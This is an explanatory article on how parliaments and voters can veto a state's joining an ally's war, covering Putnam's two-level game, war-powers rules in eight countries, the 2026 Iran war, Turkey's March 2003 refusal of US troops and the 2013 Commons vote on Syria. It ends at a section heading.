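# Parliamentary and public vetoes on joining allied military action

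## Who has to agree before a state joins an ally's war

A domestic veto on allied military action is the power of a parliament, a court, a coalition party or an electorate to keep its state out of an ally's war. Governments make promises to allies, but war powers, the rules that determine who inside a state may decide to use armed force, often give the final decision to someone else. In March 2003 the Turkish parliament rejected its government's request to let American troops open a front against Iraq from Turkish soil. In August 2013 the House of Commons voted down the British strikes on Syria that the prime minister wanted.

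Parliamentary vetoes on military deployments are common, at least in Europe. *The Bundestag as a Champion of Parliamentary Control of Military Missions* (Wagner 2017) lists Germany, Austria, Denmark, Ireland, Sweden, Switzerland and Turkey as states whose parliaments can block a deployment. The list omits Britain and France, which have two of the strongest armed forces in Europe.

### The two-level game

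In 1988 the American political scientist Robert Putnam gave the standard account of the problem, which he called a two-level game. A leader bargains with foreign governments at Level I and needs consent at home at Level II, from legislators, coalition partners and, in the end, voters. Putnam called all the foreign agreements that would win consent at home the country's "win-set". Two governments can make a deal that holds only if their win-sets overlap.

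The help a state might give an ally in a war ranges, from least to most, from overflight rights through the use of bases, air defence and air strikes to ground troops. If a prime minister would go as far as air strikes but parliament would stop at air defence, the state can deliver no more than air defence, whatever the prime minister has told the ally. More generally, if the government's limit is *g* and parliament's is *p*, the state delivers the smaller of the two, min(*g*, *p*). This simplification holds only for help that needs parliament's approval. Where ministers can open a base on their own authority, parliament's limit does not apply.

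Putnam distinguished two ways a deal can collapse. In voluntary defection, a government breaks its word because it does not want to keep it. In involuntary defection, the government intends to keep its word but fails to get the approval it needs at home. The ally goes without the promised aircraft in both cases, but the remedies differ. Pressure on a prime minister may overcome reluctance, but it does little about a lost vote.

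A difficult parliament can also help a government negotiate. Putnam, drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling, argued that a negotiator with a stubborn legislature at home can get better terms because the other side knows the legislature would reject a worse offer. That gives every government a reason to exaggerate how stubborn its legislature is. An ally who is told that parliament would never accept something cannot easily tell whether this is a forecast or a bargaining move.

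A state may bind itself this way partly because of two fears that Glenn Snyder, another American political scientist, described in a 1984 article on alliances. They are entrapment (being drawn by an ally into an unwanted war) and abandonment (being left without an ally's promised help). Snyder argued that protecting against either makes the other worse. A state that commits itself firmly is less likely to lose its ally but more likely to end up in the ally's wars, and keeping its distance has the opposite effect. A parliamentary veto protects a state's own citizens against entrapment but gives the ally reason to fear abandonment. The veto would therefore seem to lower the state's reliability, meaning how likely it is to do what it promised when asked, although a parliament that has voted for a war might also be slower to leave it.

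An alliance treaty does not remove the need for approval at home. Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Parliamentary authorization of the deployment of armed forces abroad* (2025), written by the parliament's researchers, concludes that even when an ally invokes Article 5, German forces need the consent of the Bundestag, the elected chamber, before they deploy abroad. It adds that a refusal would probably put Germany at odds with its treaty obligations, so the chamber has little political room to refuse, although it keeps the legal power to do so.

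### Four kinds of check

The most visible check is prior approval, a rule that parliament must consent before the government sends forces. Germany has the best-known version. Section 1 of the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetz* (2005), the Parliamentary Participation Act, requires the Bundestag's consent for any use of armed German forces abroad. The Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, says publicly that a deployment is lawful only with that approval. When a parliament agrees, it usually grants a mandate, which is consent to one operation with limits on task, area, troop numbers and duration.

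Britain relies on a convention, a constitutional practice that people expect governments to follow but no court enforces. In law, ministers can send forces under the royal prerogative, the old Crown powers that they now exercise. According to the Institute for Government's *Parliamentary approval for military action*, the government said in 2011 that it would let the Commons debate military action except in an emergency, and this principle then went into the Cabinet Manual, the official guide to how British government works. But in January 2024, Parliament was not sitting on the Friday of a planned deployment, and MPs had no chance to vote on it.

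According to UK Parliament's summary of a 2019 committee report, the committee wanted the government to keep the power to commit forces, but found a clear expectation, dating from the 2003 vote on Iraq, that ministers would seek Parliament's approval first wherever possible. The committee also proposed a resolution to clarify when MPs expect a say, but the Hansard Society's *Does Parliament decide on war* recounts that nothing came of it. The society thinks leadership, party politics and the type of action all affect whether MPs get a vote, which makes the next case hard to predict. This may be more awkward for an ally than a strict rule like the German Act, which lets a planner in Washington put a vote in the timetable.

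Some governments only have to inform parliament. The Dutch government must tell parliament in advance about certain deployments, but the constitution mentions no vote on them. The French government has up to three days after an operation begins to tell parliament. Being informed gives a parliament no legal power to stop an operation, though one that objects can still bring the government down by other means.

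The hardest check to observe is anticipated refusal, when a government decides not to join an operation, or not to ask parliament, because it expects to lose. This can happen under any of the rules above, and even where no rule exists, since voters are a Level II audience too. Because it leaves no record of a vote and often no documents, a count of lost votes understates how much parliaments and voters constrain governments, perhaps by a lot. It is just as easy to overstate the constraint, since a government that stays out of a war may simply think the war is a bad idea.

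### The rules in eight countries

The table shows whether a country's war-powers rule applies when it sends its own forces abroad, and whether it applies when an ally wants to operate from its territory. People often treat these as one question.

| Country | Who must approve what | Kind of check | Own troops abroad | Foreign troops on its soil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | The Grand National Assembly authorises both, by a majority of members present (constitution, Articles 92 and 96) | Prior approval | Yes | Yes |
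| Germany | The Bundestag consents to armed deployments (2005 Act, section 1) | Prior approval | Yes | No |
| Spain | The Congress of Deputies authorises operations not directly related to the defence of Spain or the national interest (2005 defence law, Article 17) | Prior approval, with exceptions | Yes | No, though parliament approves military treaties |
| Egypt | The House of Representatives approves combat abroad by two-thirds of all members (constitution, Article 152) | Prior approval | Yes, for combat | No, though voters approve some treaties |
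| Britain | Ministers decide; the Commons expects a debate first | Convention | Yes | No |
| Netherlands | The government informs parliament in advance (constitution, Article 100); parliament approves a declaration of war (Article 96) | Duty to inform | Yes | No |
| France | The government informs parliament within three days; parliament approves any extension beyond four months (constitution, Article 35) | Duty to inform, then approval | Yes | No |
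| United States | Congress declares war (constitution, Article I); the president reports within 48 hours and needs authorisation after 60 days (War Powers Resolution, 1973) | Duty to report, then approval | Yes | No |

Only Turkey has a "yes" in both columns. Article 92, in the Constitute Project's *Turkey 1982 (rev. 2011)*, requires the Assembly's approval both to send Turkish forces abroad and to admit foreign forces to Turkey. That is why an American request for transit came to a vote in 2003. However, the article exempts cases where a treaty or "the rules of international courtesy" require the step, so a government that wants to avoid a vote can argue that a treaty requires it.

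Elsewhere, parliament has less control over foreign forces and exercises it earlier. The Spanish constitution, in the English text of the Boletín Oficial del Estado (1978), requires parliament to authorise treaties of a military nature in advance. This gives parliament a say over the agreement that lets an ally keep a base, but no separate vote on each flight from it. France can make even that agreement without a law, because defence agreements are not on the constitution's list of treaties that need one, according to the Assemblée nationale's *La déclaration de guerre et les interventions armées à l’étranger*. British law doesn't require a vote on the use of bases either, though some MPs have wanted one. The UK Parliament's *Military Action (Parliamentary Approval) (No. 2) Bill*, a private member's bill from the 2024–26 session, would have made ministers get approval before other nations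 used British bases for armed conflict, and withdraw permission if Parliament said no.

The size of the required majority also matters. In Turkey, a motion needs the votes of more than half of the members present, and at least a quarter of all seats plus one. A member who attends but abstains therefore makes the motion harder to pass. Egypt requires a much larger majority. Under Article 152, in the Constitute Project's *Egypt 2014 (rev. 2019)*, the president must consult the National Defence Council and then win the votes of two-thirds of all members of the House, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. Article 151 also requires a referendum on treaties of alliance and treaties that concern sovereignty.

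Egypt has the strictest formal rule in the table, but it has not been much of an obstacle in practice. Hürriyet Daily News' *Egypt’s parliament approves military support for Saudi Arabia* reports how it worked in October 2026, when missiles and drones from the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement in Yemen, were hitting the kingdom. The council, which President Abdel Fattah al-Sisi chairs, decided on 18 October to support Saudi Arabia. On 26 October, parliament authorised defensive help, to be given if Riyadh asked. A two-thirds rule is a poor guide to the chance of a refusal when the president's supporters fill the chamber. The vote is also notable because parliament consented before the ally had made a request.

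Spanish law restricts some military missions even when a parliamentary majority supports them. Article 19 of the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Ley Orgánica 5/2005, de 17 de noviembre, de la Defensa Nacional* (2005) sets conditions for missions not directly related to the defence of Spain or the national interest. The host state must have requested the mission, the UN Security Council must have authorised it, or an organisation such as the EU or NATO must have agreed on it. The mission must also have a defensive, humanitarian or peacekeeping purpose and conform to the UN Charter. An offensive war by two allies acting on their own would be unlikely to meet any of these conditions. A determined government could avoid them by interpreting "national interest" broadly. Parliament could also amend the article by an ordinary majority, because that part of the law has only ordinary rank.

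According to the Constitute Project's *Netherlands 1814 (rev. 2008)*, the Dutch armed forces exist to defend the kingdom and its interests and to uphold the international legal order. Article 100 requires advance notice only of deployments for the legal order. If the government described an operation as defence, Article 100 as worded would not require notice.

Under Article 35 of the French constitution (Constitute Project, *France 1958 (rev. 2008)*), parliament votes on whether to extend a military operation after four months, which is a long time in an air war. By then soldiers are already in the field and withdrawal has drawbacks. The government needs no further vote, however long the operation lasts. The Assemblée nationale lists seven such votes between 2008 and 2015, on operations from Afghanistan to Syria, and parliament approved the extension every time. The vote therefore looks like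 a formality, but governments may also have ended unpopular operations before the deadline because they expected parliament to refuse. The list cannot show whether that happened.

Most of these systems have an exception for emergencies. Turkey's president can act alone only if Turkey comes under sudden attack while the Assembly is not in session. In Germany, section 5 of the *Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2005) lets the government act before parliament approves when danger is imminent, or when public debate would endanger people it is trying to rescue. If Germany itself is attacked, parliament's declaration of a "state of defence" also authorises deployment at home and abroad. Spain's exception is the most useful to an ally because it covers missions that need a rapid response under international commitments. In the most urgent cases, the government can act first and ask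 Congress to ratify the decision afterwards.

### The 2026 war on Iran

The House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026) describes the first weeks of the American and Israeli war on Iran, the most recent large test of these rules. The United States and Israel began strikes on 28 February 2026, with the stated aims of bringing about regime change and hitting Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. Iran struck back at Israel, American bases and Arab states, attacked British bases in Bahrain, Qatar and Cyprus, and said it would shut the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil. On 1 March the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said American forces could use British bases for a "specific and limited defensive purpose", which was to destroy Iranian missiles at source. On 20 March his government extended this to strikes on the missile sites Iran was using against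 ships. A conditional ceasefire followed on 8 April. On 13 April the United States began a blockade of ships heading for Iranian ports, while Pakistan mediated talks.

British aircraft intercepted missiles over the region, but Britain took no part in the strikes on Iran. The other large European states reacted very differently from one another. According to *Europe’s Disjointed Response to the U.S.–Israeli War With Iran* (Matthijs, 2026), Washington had consulted its European allies little or not at all, but still expected to use their bases. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, condemned the attacks and refused the use of Spanish bases, even after President Trump threatened to cut off relations. France warned about international law and sent an aircraft carrier to protect its own interests in the region. Italy's defence minister called the strikes inconsistent with international law. The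 German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, sympathised with the war's aims, and Poland gave political support.

The allies had not promised to join this war, and Washington mainly wanted to use runways, which in Britain and Spain was for ministers to decide. Hardly any of this, then, is a case of a parliament breaking a promise. Spain's refusal also shows how hard it is to identify anticipated refusal. Sánchez may have feared Congress or the voters, but he had also condemned the war in public, which would explain the decision just as well.

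The same question arises for any group of states that might one day enforce limits on AI together. AI restraint here means agreed limits on developing or running the most capable AI systems, and enforcement means what states do to make others keep those limits, from export controls and inspections to sabotage and air strikes. A government that accepts such limits is relying on its partners to act if another state breaks them. A leader who gives that assurance at a summit has completed only Level I. German aircraft could not join a strike on a foreign data centre without the Bundestag's consent, while an ally's aircraft might use a British base without any vote. The emergency exceptions may not help much, since Turkey's requires an armed attack and Germany's requires imminent danger or a rescue. Lawyers would have to argue that a forbidden training run meets one of these conditions, and they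 might lose. The coalition would then have to win its votes in public, where the state it meant to stop could follow the debate.

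## How Turkey's parliament refused American troops in March 2003

On 1 March 2003 the Turkish parliament failed to pass a motion allowing American forces to invade Iraq from Turkish soil. The governing party held almost two-thirds of the seats, and more deputies voted for the motion than against it. By then the two governments had bargained for months, and American ships carrying an armoured division's equipment were waiting off the Turkish coast.

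### The American request

The Pentagon wanted to attack Iraq from Kuwait in the south and Turkey in the north. Migdalovitz's *Iraq* (2003), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, traces the negotiations. Washington first asked to bring in more than 80,000 troops. Turkey offered to take 15,000, which the Pentagon considered too few to open a second front. The two governments eventually settled on 62,000 troops, 255 warplanes and 65 helicopters for six months. The United States had kept only 25,000 troops in Turkey at the height of the Cold War, and in the 1991 Gulf War it had flown from Turkish bases without asking for a ground front.

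The Turkish government changed during the talks, which had begun in mid-2002. In November 2002, the Justice and Development Party (AKP), a new party with Islamist roots and little experience of office, won 363 of the 550 seats in parliament. Its leaders had to deal with a deep recession, a European Union summit and negotiations over Cyprus, and did not turn to Iraq until mid-January.

Much of the bargaining was about money. Turks put their losses from the closing of the Iraqi border after 1990 at $30 billion to $100 billion, and felt that nobody had compensated them. Press reports of what Ankara wanted this time ranged from $32 billion to $92 billion. Washington offered $6 billion, of which $2 billion was military aid and $4 billion economic aid. Turkey could use the economic aid to back $24 billion of cheaper loans, and the US Treasury would lend $8.5 billion until those arrived.

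The other large subject was northern Iraq, where the Kurds had largely governed themselves since 1991. Turkey had fought the PKK, a Kurdish separatist group, from 1984 to 1999 in a war that killed about 30,000 people, and it feared that an independent Kurdish state next door would revive the conflict. Under the draft deal, Turkish troops, possibly 40,000 of them, would have followed the Americans into a strip of Iraq about 20 kilometres deep. They would have stayed for 18 months and kept out of the fighting against Saddam Hussein's army. Iraqi Kurdish leaders publicly rejected this plan.

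Parliament had already approved some of the preparations on 6 February, when it let the United States upgrade Turkish bases and ports, at a reported cost of $200 million to $300 million, and admitted about 3,500 American technicians and soldiers for three months to do the work. American forces also used this permission as cover to unload military vehicles and move them to sites near the Iraqi border, so some of the invasion force's equipment was in Turkey before parliament voted on admitting the force itself. The earlier approval may have made the final one easier to refuse, though a series of small approvals can have the opposite effect. Turkish newspapers treated the waiting ships as proof that Washington took the country's consent for granted.

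The Turkish government was in no hurry, because it believed that the Americans could not open a northern front without it and that delay would improve the terms. Yaşar Yakış, the foreign minister during the talks, later called this a "very serious strategic mistake", since the Pentagon used the time to make other plans.

### The count

On 25 February the cabinet sent parliament a single motion to admit the American force and to send Turkish troops abroad. On the morning of 1 March the AKP's leader, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, met the party's deputies and asked each to write a preference on a piece of paper. Taydaş and Özdamar, who interviewed ministers and deputies of the time, report in *A Divided Government, an Ideological Parliament, and an Insecure Leader* (2013) that Erdoğan counted the papers and expected to win by nearly 50 votes.

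This estimate can be reconstructed. According to Migdalovitz, about 30 deputies had told the leadership they would vote against the motion, and 15 had said they would abstain. The AKP had 361 deputies in the chamber that day, so 45 defections would have left 316 votes in favour, 49 more than the motion needed. Instead, 97 AKP deputies withheld their support, and about half of them had hidden their intentions from their leader a few hours earlier.

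Parliament debated behind closed doors for almost four hours. The American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL (2003) reported that deputies came out and told journalists the motion had passed. Forty minutes later the speaker, Bülent Arınç, announced that it had failed. The count was 264 for, 250 against and 19 abstaining, with 17 members absent. The US State Department had reportedly already drafted a statement of thanks.

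The confusion came from Turkey's rule that a motion needs a majority of the members present. With 533 members present, the government needed 267 votes and got 264. If parliament had counted only votes for and against, the government would have won by 14.

The abstentions decided the result because the motion needed a majority of the members present, including those who abstained. Its 264 votes would have been a majority of 527 members or fewer, so it would have passed if six of the 19 abstainers had left before the vote.

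Some reports give a slightly different result. German broadcaster DW's *Turkish Parliament Refuses to Allow U.S. Troops In* (2003) gives 251 votes against. That would make 534 members present and raise the threshold to 268, but DW gives it as 267. Adding the 17 absentees would also bring the total to 551 deputies in a chamber of 550. The correct figure must be 250.

Sources also disagree about the size of the rebellion. Migdalovitz and Cagaptay (2003), in *An Accident on the Road to U.S.-Turkish Cooperation in Iraq*, say that 99 AKP deputies voted against the motion. Taydaş and Özdamar say that 97 did not vote for it, which fits the totals better. If all 172 deputies present from outside the AKP voted no, the other 78 noes and all 19 abstentions came from the AKP, which makes 97. This is an inference, because the ballot was secret.

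### Why the majority did not hold

The AKP could have lost 94 of its 361 votes and still passed the motion without votes from outside the party. The main opposition party, the secular and nationalist CHP, voted against the motion as a bloc, while the AKP gave its members a free vote. The cabinet had unanimously sent the motion to parliament, but Migdalovitz reports that three ministers then voted against it.

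It was not clear who led the government. A court had barred Erdoğan from office for publicly reciting a poem that it considered an incitement to religious hatred, so his deputy, Abdullah Gül, was prime minister. Erdoğan held no government post but conducted much of the diplomacy, and President Bush received him at the White House. Erdoğan wanted the motion to pass. Gül had doubts but worked for it under pressure from Erdoğan. Arınç, the speaker, opposed it and encouraged others to do the same. When someone warned Gül that a refusal would damage relations with Washington, he replied that he might be able to explain the war to the opposition, but not to his own party.

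Taydaş and Özdamar think Erdoğan wanted the motion to succeed without appearing to support it. He was about to stand in the by-election that would let him become prime minister and feared that a fight over Iraq would split the party before then. Since his paper ballot showed a comfortable win, he saw no need to impose a party line. Reports from the time suggest he supported the motion more openly. RFE/RL described his "insistent plea" that Turkey must help the Americans if it wanted a say in Iraq's future, and Cagaptay quotes him telling deputies that people would forget their opposition to the war if their pay came three days late. He seems to have argued for the motion without ordering anyone to vote for it.

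The party was also hard to unite on this subject. Its members included Islamists, nationalists, centrists and Kurds, and most of these groups had their own reason to object. Islamists did not want to help attack a Muslim country. Nationalists distrusted a large foreign army in Turkey and expected the war to lead to a Kurdish state, while Kurdish members worried about what Turkish troops would do in northern Iraq. Necmettin Erbakan, a former prime minister and the old leader of Turkish Islamism, reportedly warned deputies that they would be punished in the afterlife for voting yes.

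The generals could have changed some minds. Gül hoped that they would endorse the motion, so he delayed the vote until after the 28 February meeting of the National Security Council, where civilian leaders and military commanders discussed security policy. The commanders made no recommendation. Taydaş and Özdamar offer several reasons for their silence. General Hilmi Özkök, the chief of staff, believed that soldiers should stay out of civilian politics. His officers disagreed about whether the war would help or hurt the fight against the PKK. The strongly secular high command may also have been happy to let the AKP, a party with Islamist roots, take the blame for an unpopular war, as the party's leaders suspected. Migdalovitz mentions the simpler possibility that the commanders thought the AKP was large enough to pass the motion without them.

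President Ahmet Necdet Sezer, a former head of the constitutional court, gave deputies a legal reason to refuse. He argued that Article 92 of the constitution permits foreign troops only where an action has international legitimacy. In his view, the UN Security Council's resolution of November 2002, which demanded that Iraq disarm, did not provide that legitimacy, and Turkey should wait for a second resolution that expressly authorised force. Because of the American timetable, deputies had to decide on 1 March, while the Council was still arguing over such a resolution, which it never adopted.

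In a Pew survey from the summer of 2002, 83 per cent of Turks opposed letting American forces use Turkish bases against Iraq and 13 per cent were in favour. By the time of the vote, Turkey's ambassador in Washington put opposition to the war at 95 per cent. About 50,000 people demonstrated near parliament during the debate, although DW reported only "more than 10,000". The government had spent the winter trying to prevent the war and then negotiating over it, and had done little to prepare voters for the help it meant to give the United States.

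### What parliament later approved

For a few days a second vote looked likely. The Istanbul stock market fell by more than 12 per cent on the next trading day. DW's *Turkish Leadership Weighs Second Vote on U.S. Troops* (2003) reported that party leaders were discussing a new vote, this time with party discipline. General Özkök then announced that the armed forces had agreed with the motion all along, and some deputies said they would now change their votes. The motion had fallen only three votes short, so a second vote might well have succeeded, but the AKP's leaders decided not to risk another defeat.

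Erdoğan won his by-election on 9 March and became prime minister on 14 March. By then Washington was asking only to use Turkish airspace. Turkish officials concluded that this also required parliament's consent. MEED's *Turkish parliament approves US overflight rights* (2003) records that parliament approved the request on 20 March by 332 votes to 202, with one abstention, after Erdoğan appealed to his deputies for party unity. Migdalovitz dates the vote to 19 March. The permission lasted six months and covered 11 air corridors. American aircraft were not allowed to attack from Turkish bases or refuel at them.

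Even after this vote, the government delayed opening the airspace while it asked for details of the flights and tried to get American agreement to a Turkish move into northern Iraq. It gave way on 21 March, becoming the last NATO government to open its airspace. France and Germany, which opposed the war, had already opened theirs.

Ministers agreed to further help in early April. Turkish lorries would carry food, fuel, water and medicine to American units in northern Iraq, and wounded soldiers could pass through Turkey. The government also let 204 American light vehicles cross the border.

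On 7 October parliament went much further, voting by 358 to 183 to send Turkish soldiers to Iraq for up to a year, in a force that might have reached 10,000, according to The Washington Times (2003). Washington had recently approved an $8.5 billion loan package for Turkey. Erdoğan told his deputies he would treat the vote as a vote of confidence in himself, and 358 of the 360 AKP members present supported him. The soldiers never went. Members of Iraq's American-appointed Governing Council did not want troops from any neighbouring country, and the Iraqi Kurds were especially hostile to Turkish ones.

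The refusal of 1 March applied to one request. It did not commit parliament to keeping Turkey out of the war, and within three weeks a smaller form of help won 68 more votes. The refusal of ground troops became permanent in practice only because the Pentagon stopped waiting. Even a brief veto can be decisive if it lasts longer than the ally can wait. Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *Pentagon abandons Turkey option for routing heavy armored force into northern Iraq* reported that defence officials said on 22 March that about 40 ships with the division's equipment would leave the Turkish coast for the Persian Gulf.

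Parliament twice authorised sending Turkish troops abroad in 2003, first as part of the March airspace motion, but foreign opposition blocked both deployments. In the spring, the Americans objected because they feared a clash between Turks and Kurds. President Bush told Turkey to keep its army out of northern Iraq, and Congress attached a similar condition to a new aid grant. Apart from military observers, no new Turkish forces entered northern Iraq during the invasion.

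### Two explanations compared

Political scientists found the vote puzzling because in parliamentary systems the cabinet normally makes foreign policy and its majority in parliament follows. Kesgin and Kaarbo, in *When and how parliaments influence foreign policy* (2010), treat the case as evidence of both the power and the limits of parliaments. They argue that the Turkish parliament became the main decision-maker by default, because the government showed no resolve. On this account, a more determined cabinet would have made the decision itself.

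Taydaş and Özdamar ask why the gap existed, using the decision-units framework that the political scientist Margaret Hermann and her colleagues developed. Analysts using this framework first identify who can commit the state's resources in a way that nobody else can readily reverse. This may be one dominant leader, a single group such as a cabinet, or a coalition of independent actors. They then examine the rules by which these decision-makers decide, and finally classify the outcome.

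Taydaş and Özdamar describe Turkey's decision makers as a coalition of independent actors, including the cabinet, the parliament, the president and the armed forces, none of which could decide alone. Such a coalition needs a "pivotal actor" who will accept the political risk and press the others to act. President Turgut Özal had done this in the first Gulf War. In 2003 Gül lacked the authority, and Erdoğan was not yet in office and did not want to take the risk. Taydaş and Özdamar also give more weight to belief. Islamist and left-wing campaigners opposed the deployment on different principles, and their pressure on deputies outweighed the party's interest in protecting its leaders.

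Taydaş and Özdamar call the outcome a "lopsided compromise", in which the losers keep the issue alive and reopen it later. This label is less convincing, because nobody compromised on 1 March, and they accept that without the October vote they could have classified the same decision as a plain win for one side.

Their best evidence that leadership mattered is what happened after Erdoğan took office. The three votes can be compared.

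| | 1 March | 20 March | 7 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime minister | Gül | Erdoğan | Erdoğan |
| Message to AKP deputies | Free vote | Appeal for party unity | Vote of confidence in Erdoğan |
| American ground force in Turkey | 62,000 troops | None | None |
| Turkish troops abroad | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Votes for and against | 264 to 250 | 332 to 202 | 358 to 183 |

Public opinion was hostile to the war throughout, so it cannot by itself explain why the first motion failed and the other two passed. *A Government Devoid of Strong Leadership* (2021) similarly argues that the media and the public had mainly indirect effects, and that their influence depended on an indecisive executive. Erdoğan replaced Gül as prime minister between the first and second votes, and Kesgin later compared how each handled the crisis. But the request also changed. The later motions did not bring a foreign army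 into Turkey, which many nationalists had objected to most. The October motion was arguably riskier for Turkish soldiers, but it came after Saddam's fall and with American loans on offer.

A second vote on the 62,000 troops, with Erdoğan as prime minister, would have distinguished between the two explanations. Without it, the case for leadership is good but unproven. The narrow margin also makes it pointless to look for a single cause. If the three ministers who reportedly voted no had supported their own cabinet's motion, it would have received exactly the 267 votes it needed. A statement of support from the generals or a UN resolution might also have been enough. American officials could have known about the free vote, the generals' silence and Erdoğan's refusal, as party leader, to order members to support the motion, but not that half of the rebels were lying to him.

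### Whether the refusal changed the war

The immediate military effect was the loss of the northern front. The 4th Infantry Division, which had been due to drive south from Turkey, had its equipment at sea and its soldiers at a base in Texas. It reached Kuwait in early April. Its first units met no resistance when they entered southern Iraq in mid-April, according to Fox News' *Advance Elements of Vaunted 4th ID On the Move*.

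American commanders improvised a smaller front in northern Iraq. *Operation Northern Delay*, Robinson's study for the US Army's staff college, describes how the 173rd Airborne Brigade parachuted in and fought alongside air force and special operations units. The aircraft carrying the paratroopers crossed Turkey, so the vote of 20 March partly made up for the vote of 1 March.

During the fighting, Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, told Congress that the war would have been closer to ending if the Americans had had an armoured force in the north. Migdalovitz wrote in May 2003 that the lack of such a force had let Saddam move troops south to defend Baghdad. Those troops may have made the advance harder, but they did not delay it for long. Hosmer (2007), in *Why the Iraqi resistance to the coalition invasion was so weak*, notes that the regime fell in less than three weeks, with relatively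 few coalition casualties. A second front could therefore have saved little time. Middle East Forum's *A comedy of errors* also judges that Turkish territory was highly desirable to the Americans but not indispensable.

Asked in March 2005 about the greatest mistake of the war, Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, said that a division coming from the north would have captured or killed more of Saddam's supporters and so weakened the insurgency. The Los Angeles Times' *Defense Chief Reflects on Invasion Regrets* quotes two defence analysts in response. Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution blamed the chaos after Saddam's fall and the Pentagon's failure to plan for it, and said the Pentagon could have postponed the invasion by a week or two until the division arrived. Thomas Donnelly of the American Enterprise Institute thought a northern force would have made a "huge" but "transitory"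 difference to stability in the north.

The US Army's own history, *The U.S. Army in the Iraq War* by Rayburn, Sobchak and colleagues, gives little support to Rumsfeld's explanation. Its executive summary attributes the collapse of order to an invasion force that planners had deliberately kept small and to the occupation authorities' first decisions, and does not mention Turkey. Rumsfeld was responsible for the size of that force, which gave him a reason to prefer an explanation that blamed Turkey. An extra division in the north in April might have caught some people who later joined the insurgency, but it would not have filled the security gap across the whole country.

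The refusal probably had more effect on Turkey's position. Turkey lost the $6 billion package and instead received a $1 billion grant, which could support up to $8.5 billion in loans. It also lost the agreed role for its army in northern Iraq. With few American troops in the area, Kurdish fighters entered the oil city of Kirkuk on 10 April, three days before American armour arrived. Turkish diplomats had spent months seeking assurances that this would not happen.

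## How the House of Commons kept Britain out of Syria in 2013

On 29 August 2013 the House of Commons voted by 285 to 272 against a motion that the prime minister, David Cameron, had hoped would lead to British air strikes on Syria. No prime minister had lost a vote on military action since Lord North in 1782. Cameron had no legal duty to hold the vote, and the motion would not have authorised any strikes, because he had promised MPs a second vote before British forces took part. He still gave up on British strikes that night.

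### How votes on war became a habit

British courts cannot review how ministers use the royal prerogative to send forces into action. For most of the twentieth century, ministers let MPs discuss wars without deciding on them. They usually held adjournment debates, in which MPs discuss the war on a formal motion to end the day's sitting and the government can ignore the result. The political scientist James Strong, in *Why parliament now decides on war* (2014), found only one direct vote on military action that century, on Korea in 1950. Margaret Thatcher fought the Falklands War without such a vote, and Tony Blair held only adjournment debates on Kosovo, Sierra Leone and Afghanistan.

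Blair wanted to handle Iraq in the same way. In early 2002 he refused even to hold a debate, and that summer a Labour MP arranged an unofficial sitting of the Commons, which the BBC offered to broadcast. Blair then recalled Parliament for a debate, but he resisted a vote until after January 2003. He gave way because much of his party opposed the war and he hoped winning a vote would make the invasion legitimate. He promised to resign if he lost. MPs approved the war by 412 to 149. RUSI's *‘Unconventional Practices’*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, counts only 254 Labour MPs among those in favour, too few to win without the Conservatives.

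Politicians of all the main parties began to treat this vote as a precedent, although a single vote did not establish a convention. In 2007 William Hague, then a leading Conservative in opposition, called for such votes to become the norm. Gordon Brown's government considered a law on war powers but decided that a convention would be enough. Cameron, who became prime minister of a Conservative–Liberal Democrat coalition in 2010, promised MPs a vote on Libya in March 2011. They approved the operation by 557 to 13.

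By then British forces had been in action for a weekend. Several MPs complained that it is much harder to vote for pulling forces out of combat than against sending them. Hague, now foreign secretary, promised them that in similar circumstances the House would sit before the fighting started. Because of this promise, Cameron brought MPs back from their holidays in August 2013.

### From the attack to the vote

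Syria had been in civil war for more than two years when chemical weapons killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus on 21 August. In the official record of the Commons debate, Hansard's *Syria and the Use of Chemical Weapons* (2013), Cameron cites Médecins Sans Frontières as reporting that three hospitals received about 3,600 patients in three hours and that at least 350 of them died. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, thought it "highly likely" that President Assad's forces were responsible. President Obama had earlier called the use of chemical weapons a "red line", and he and Cameron agreed that they had to respond.

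On Tuesday 27 August Cameron announced that the Commons would meet on Thursday, four days before the end of its summer recess. That gave the government's whips, the MPs who organise their party's votes, two days to find a majority. BBC News' *How did the government let a defeat over Syria happen?* notes that Blair's whips had had weeks. Alistair Burt, a Foreign Office minister, sounded out about a dozen colleagues and found only three he could rely on.

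An early sign of trouble came two months before the debate, when 81 Conservative MPs used an open letter to demand a vote on any decision to arm the Syrian rebels (Watson, 2018, *Pacifism or Pragmatism?*).

Cameron therefore needed the Labour Party. He met its leader, Ed Miliband, on the Tuesday, and they stayed in contact the next day. Fearing defeat, Cameron gave up his original plan the day before the vote and added conditions to his motion to win Miliband over. UN inspectors would finish their initial work in Damascus, the Security Council would consider their findings, and the Commons would vote a second time before Britain took any direct part in strikes. These conditions ruled out British action that weekend, when many MPs expected the Americans to attack.

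According to Watson, Cameron thought he had Miliband's support until 5.15 on Wednesday afternoon. Government sources told the BBC that Miliband had at first been clear and then wavered. Douglas Alexander, Labour's foreign affairs spokesman, said the party had been open to supporting the government but had never offered unconditional support. On Thursday morning Labour submitted its own amendment.

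The concessions also made MPs suspicious, because they could not see why they had come back early if nothing could happen for days. The Labour MP Joan Ruddock told Cameron that the House could have debated everything in his motion on Monday, and that she thought he wanted cover for strikes at the weekend. Labour's leaders said that Downing Street staff had told journalists much the same thing. *Interpreting the Syria vote* (Strong, 2015) describes how, during the closing speech by Nick Clegg, the deputy prime minister and Liberal Democrat leader, one MP after another asked him to confirm that the government would not treat a yes vote as permission to attack at once, even though he confirmed it each time.

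MPs rejected Labour's amendment by 332 to 220 and then the government's motion by 285 to 272 (UK Parliament, *House of Commons debate on Syria*, 2013). Miliband asked Cameron to promise not to use the royal prerogative to join the strikes anyway, and Cameron agreed. The New Statesman reported that Cameron accepted that the House had passed neither the amendment nor the motion, but said it was clear that Parliament did not want military action.

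### Two similar texts and no majority

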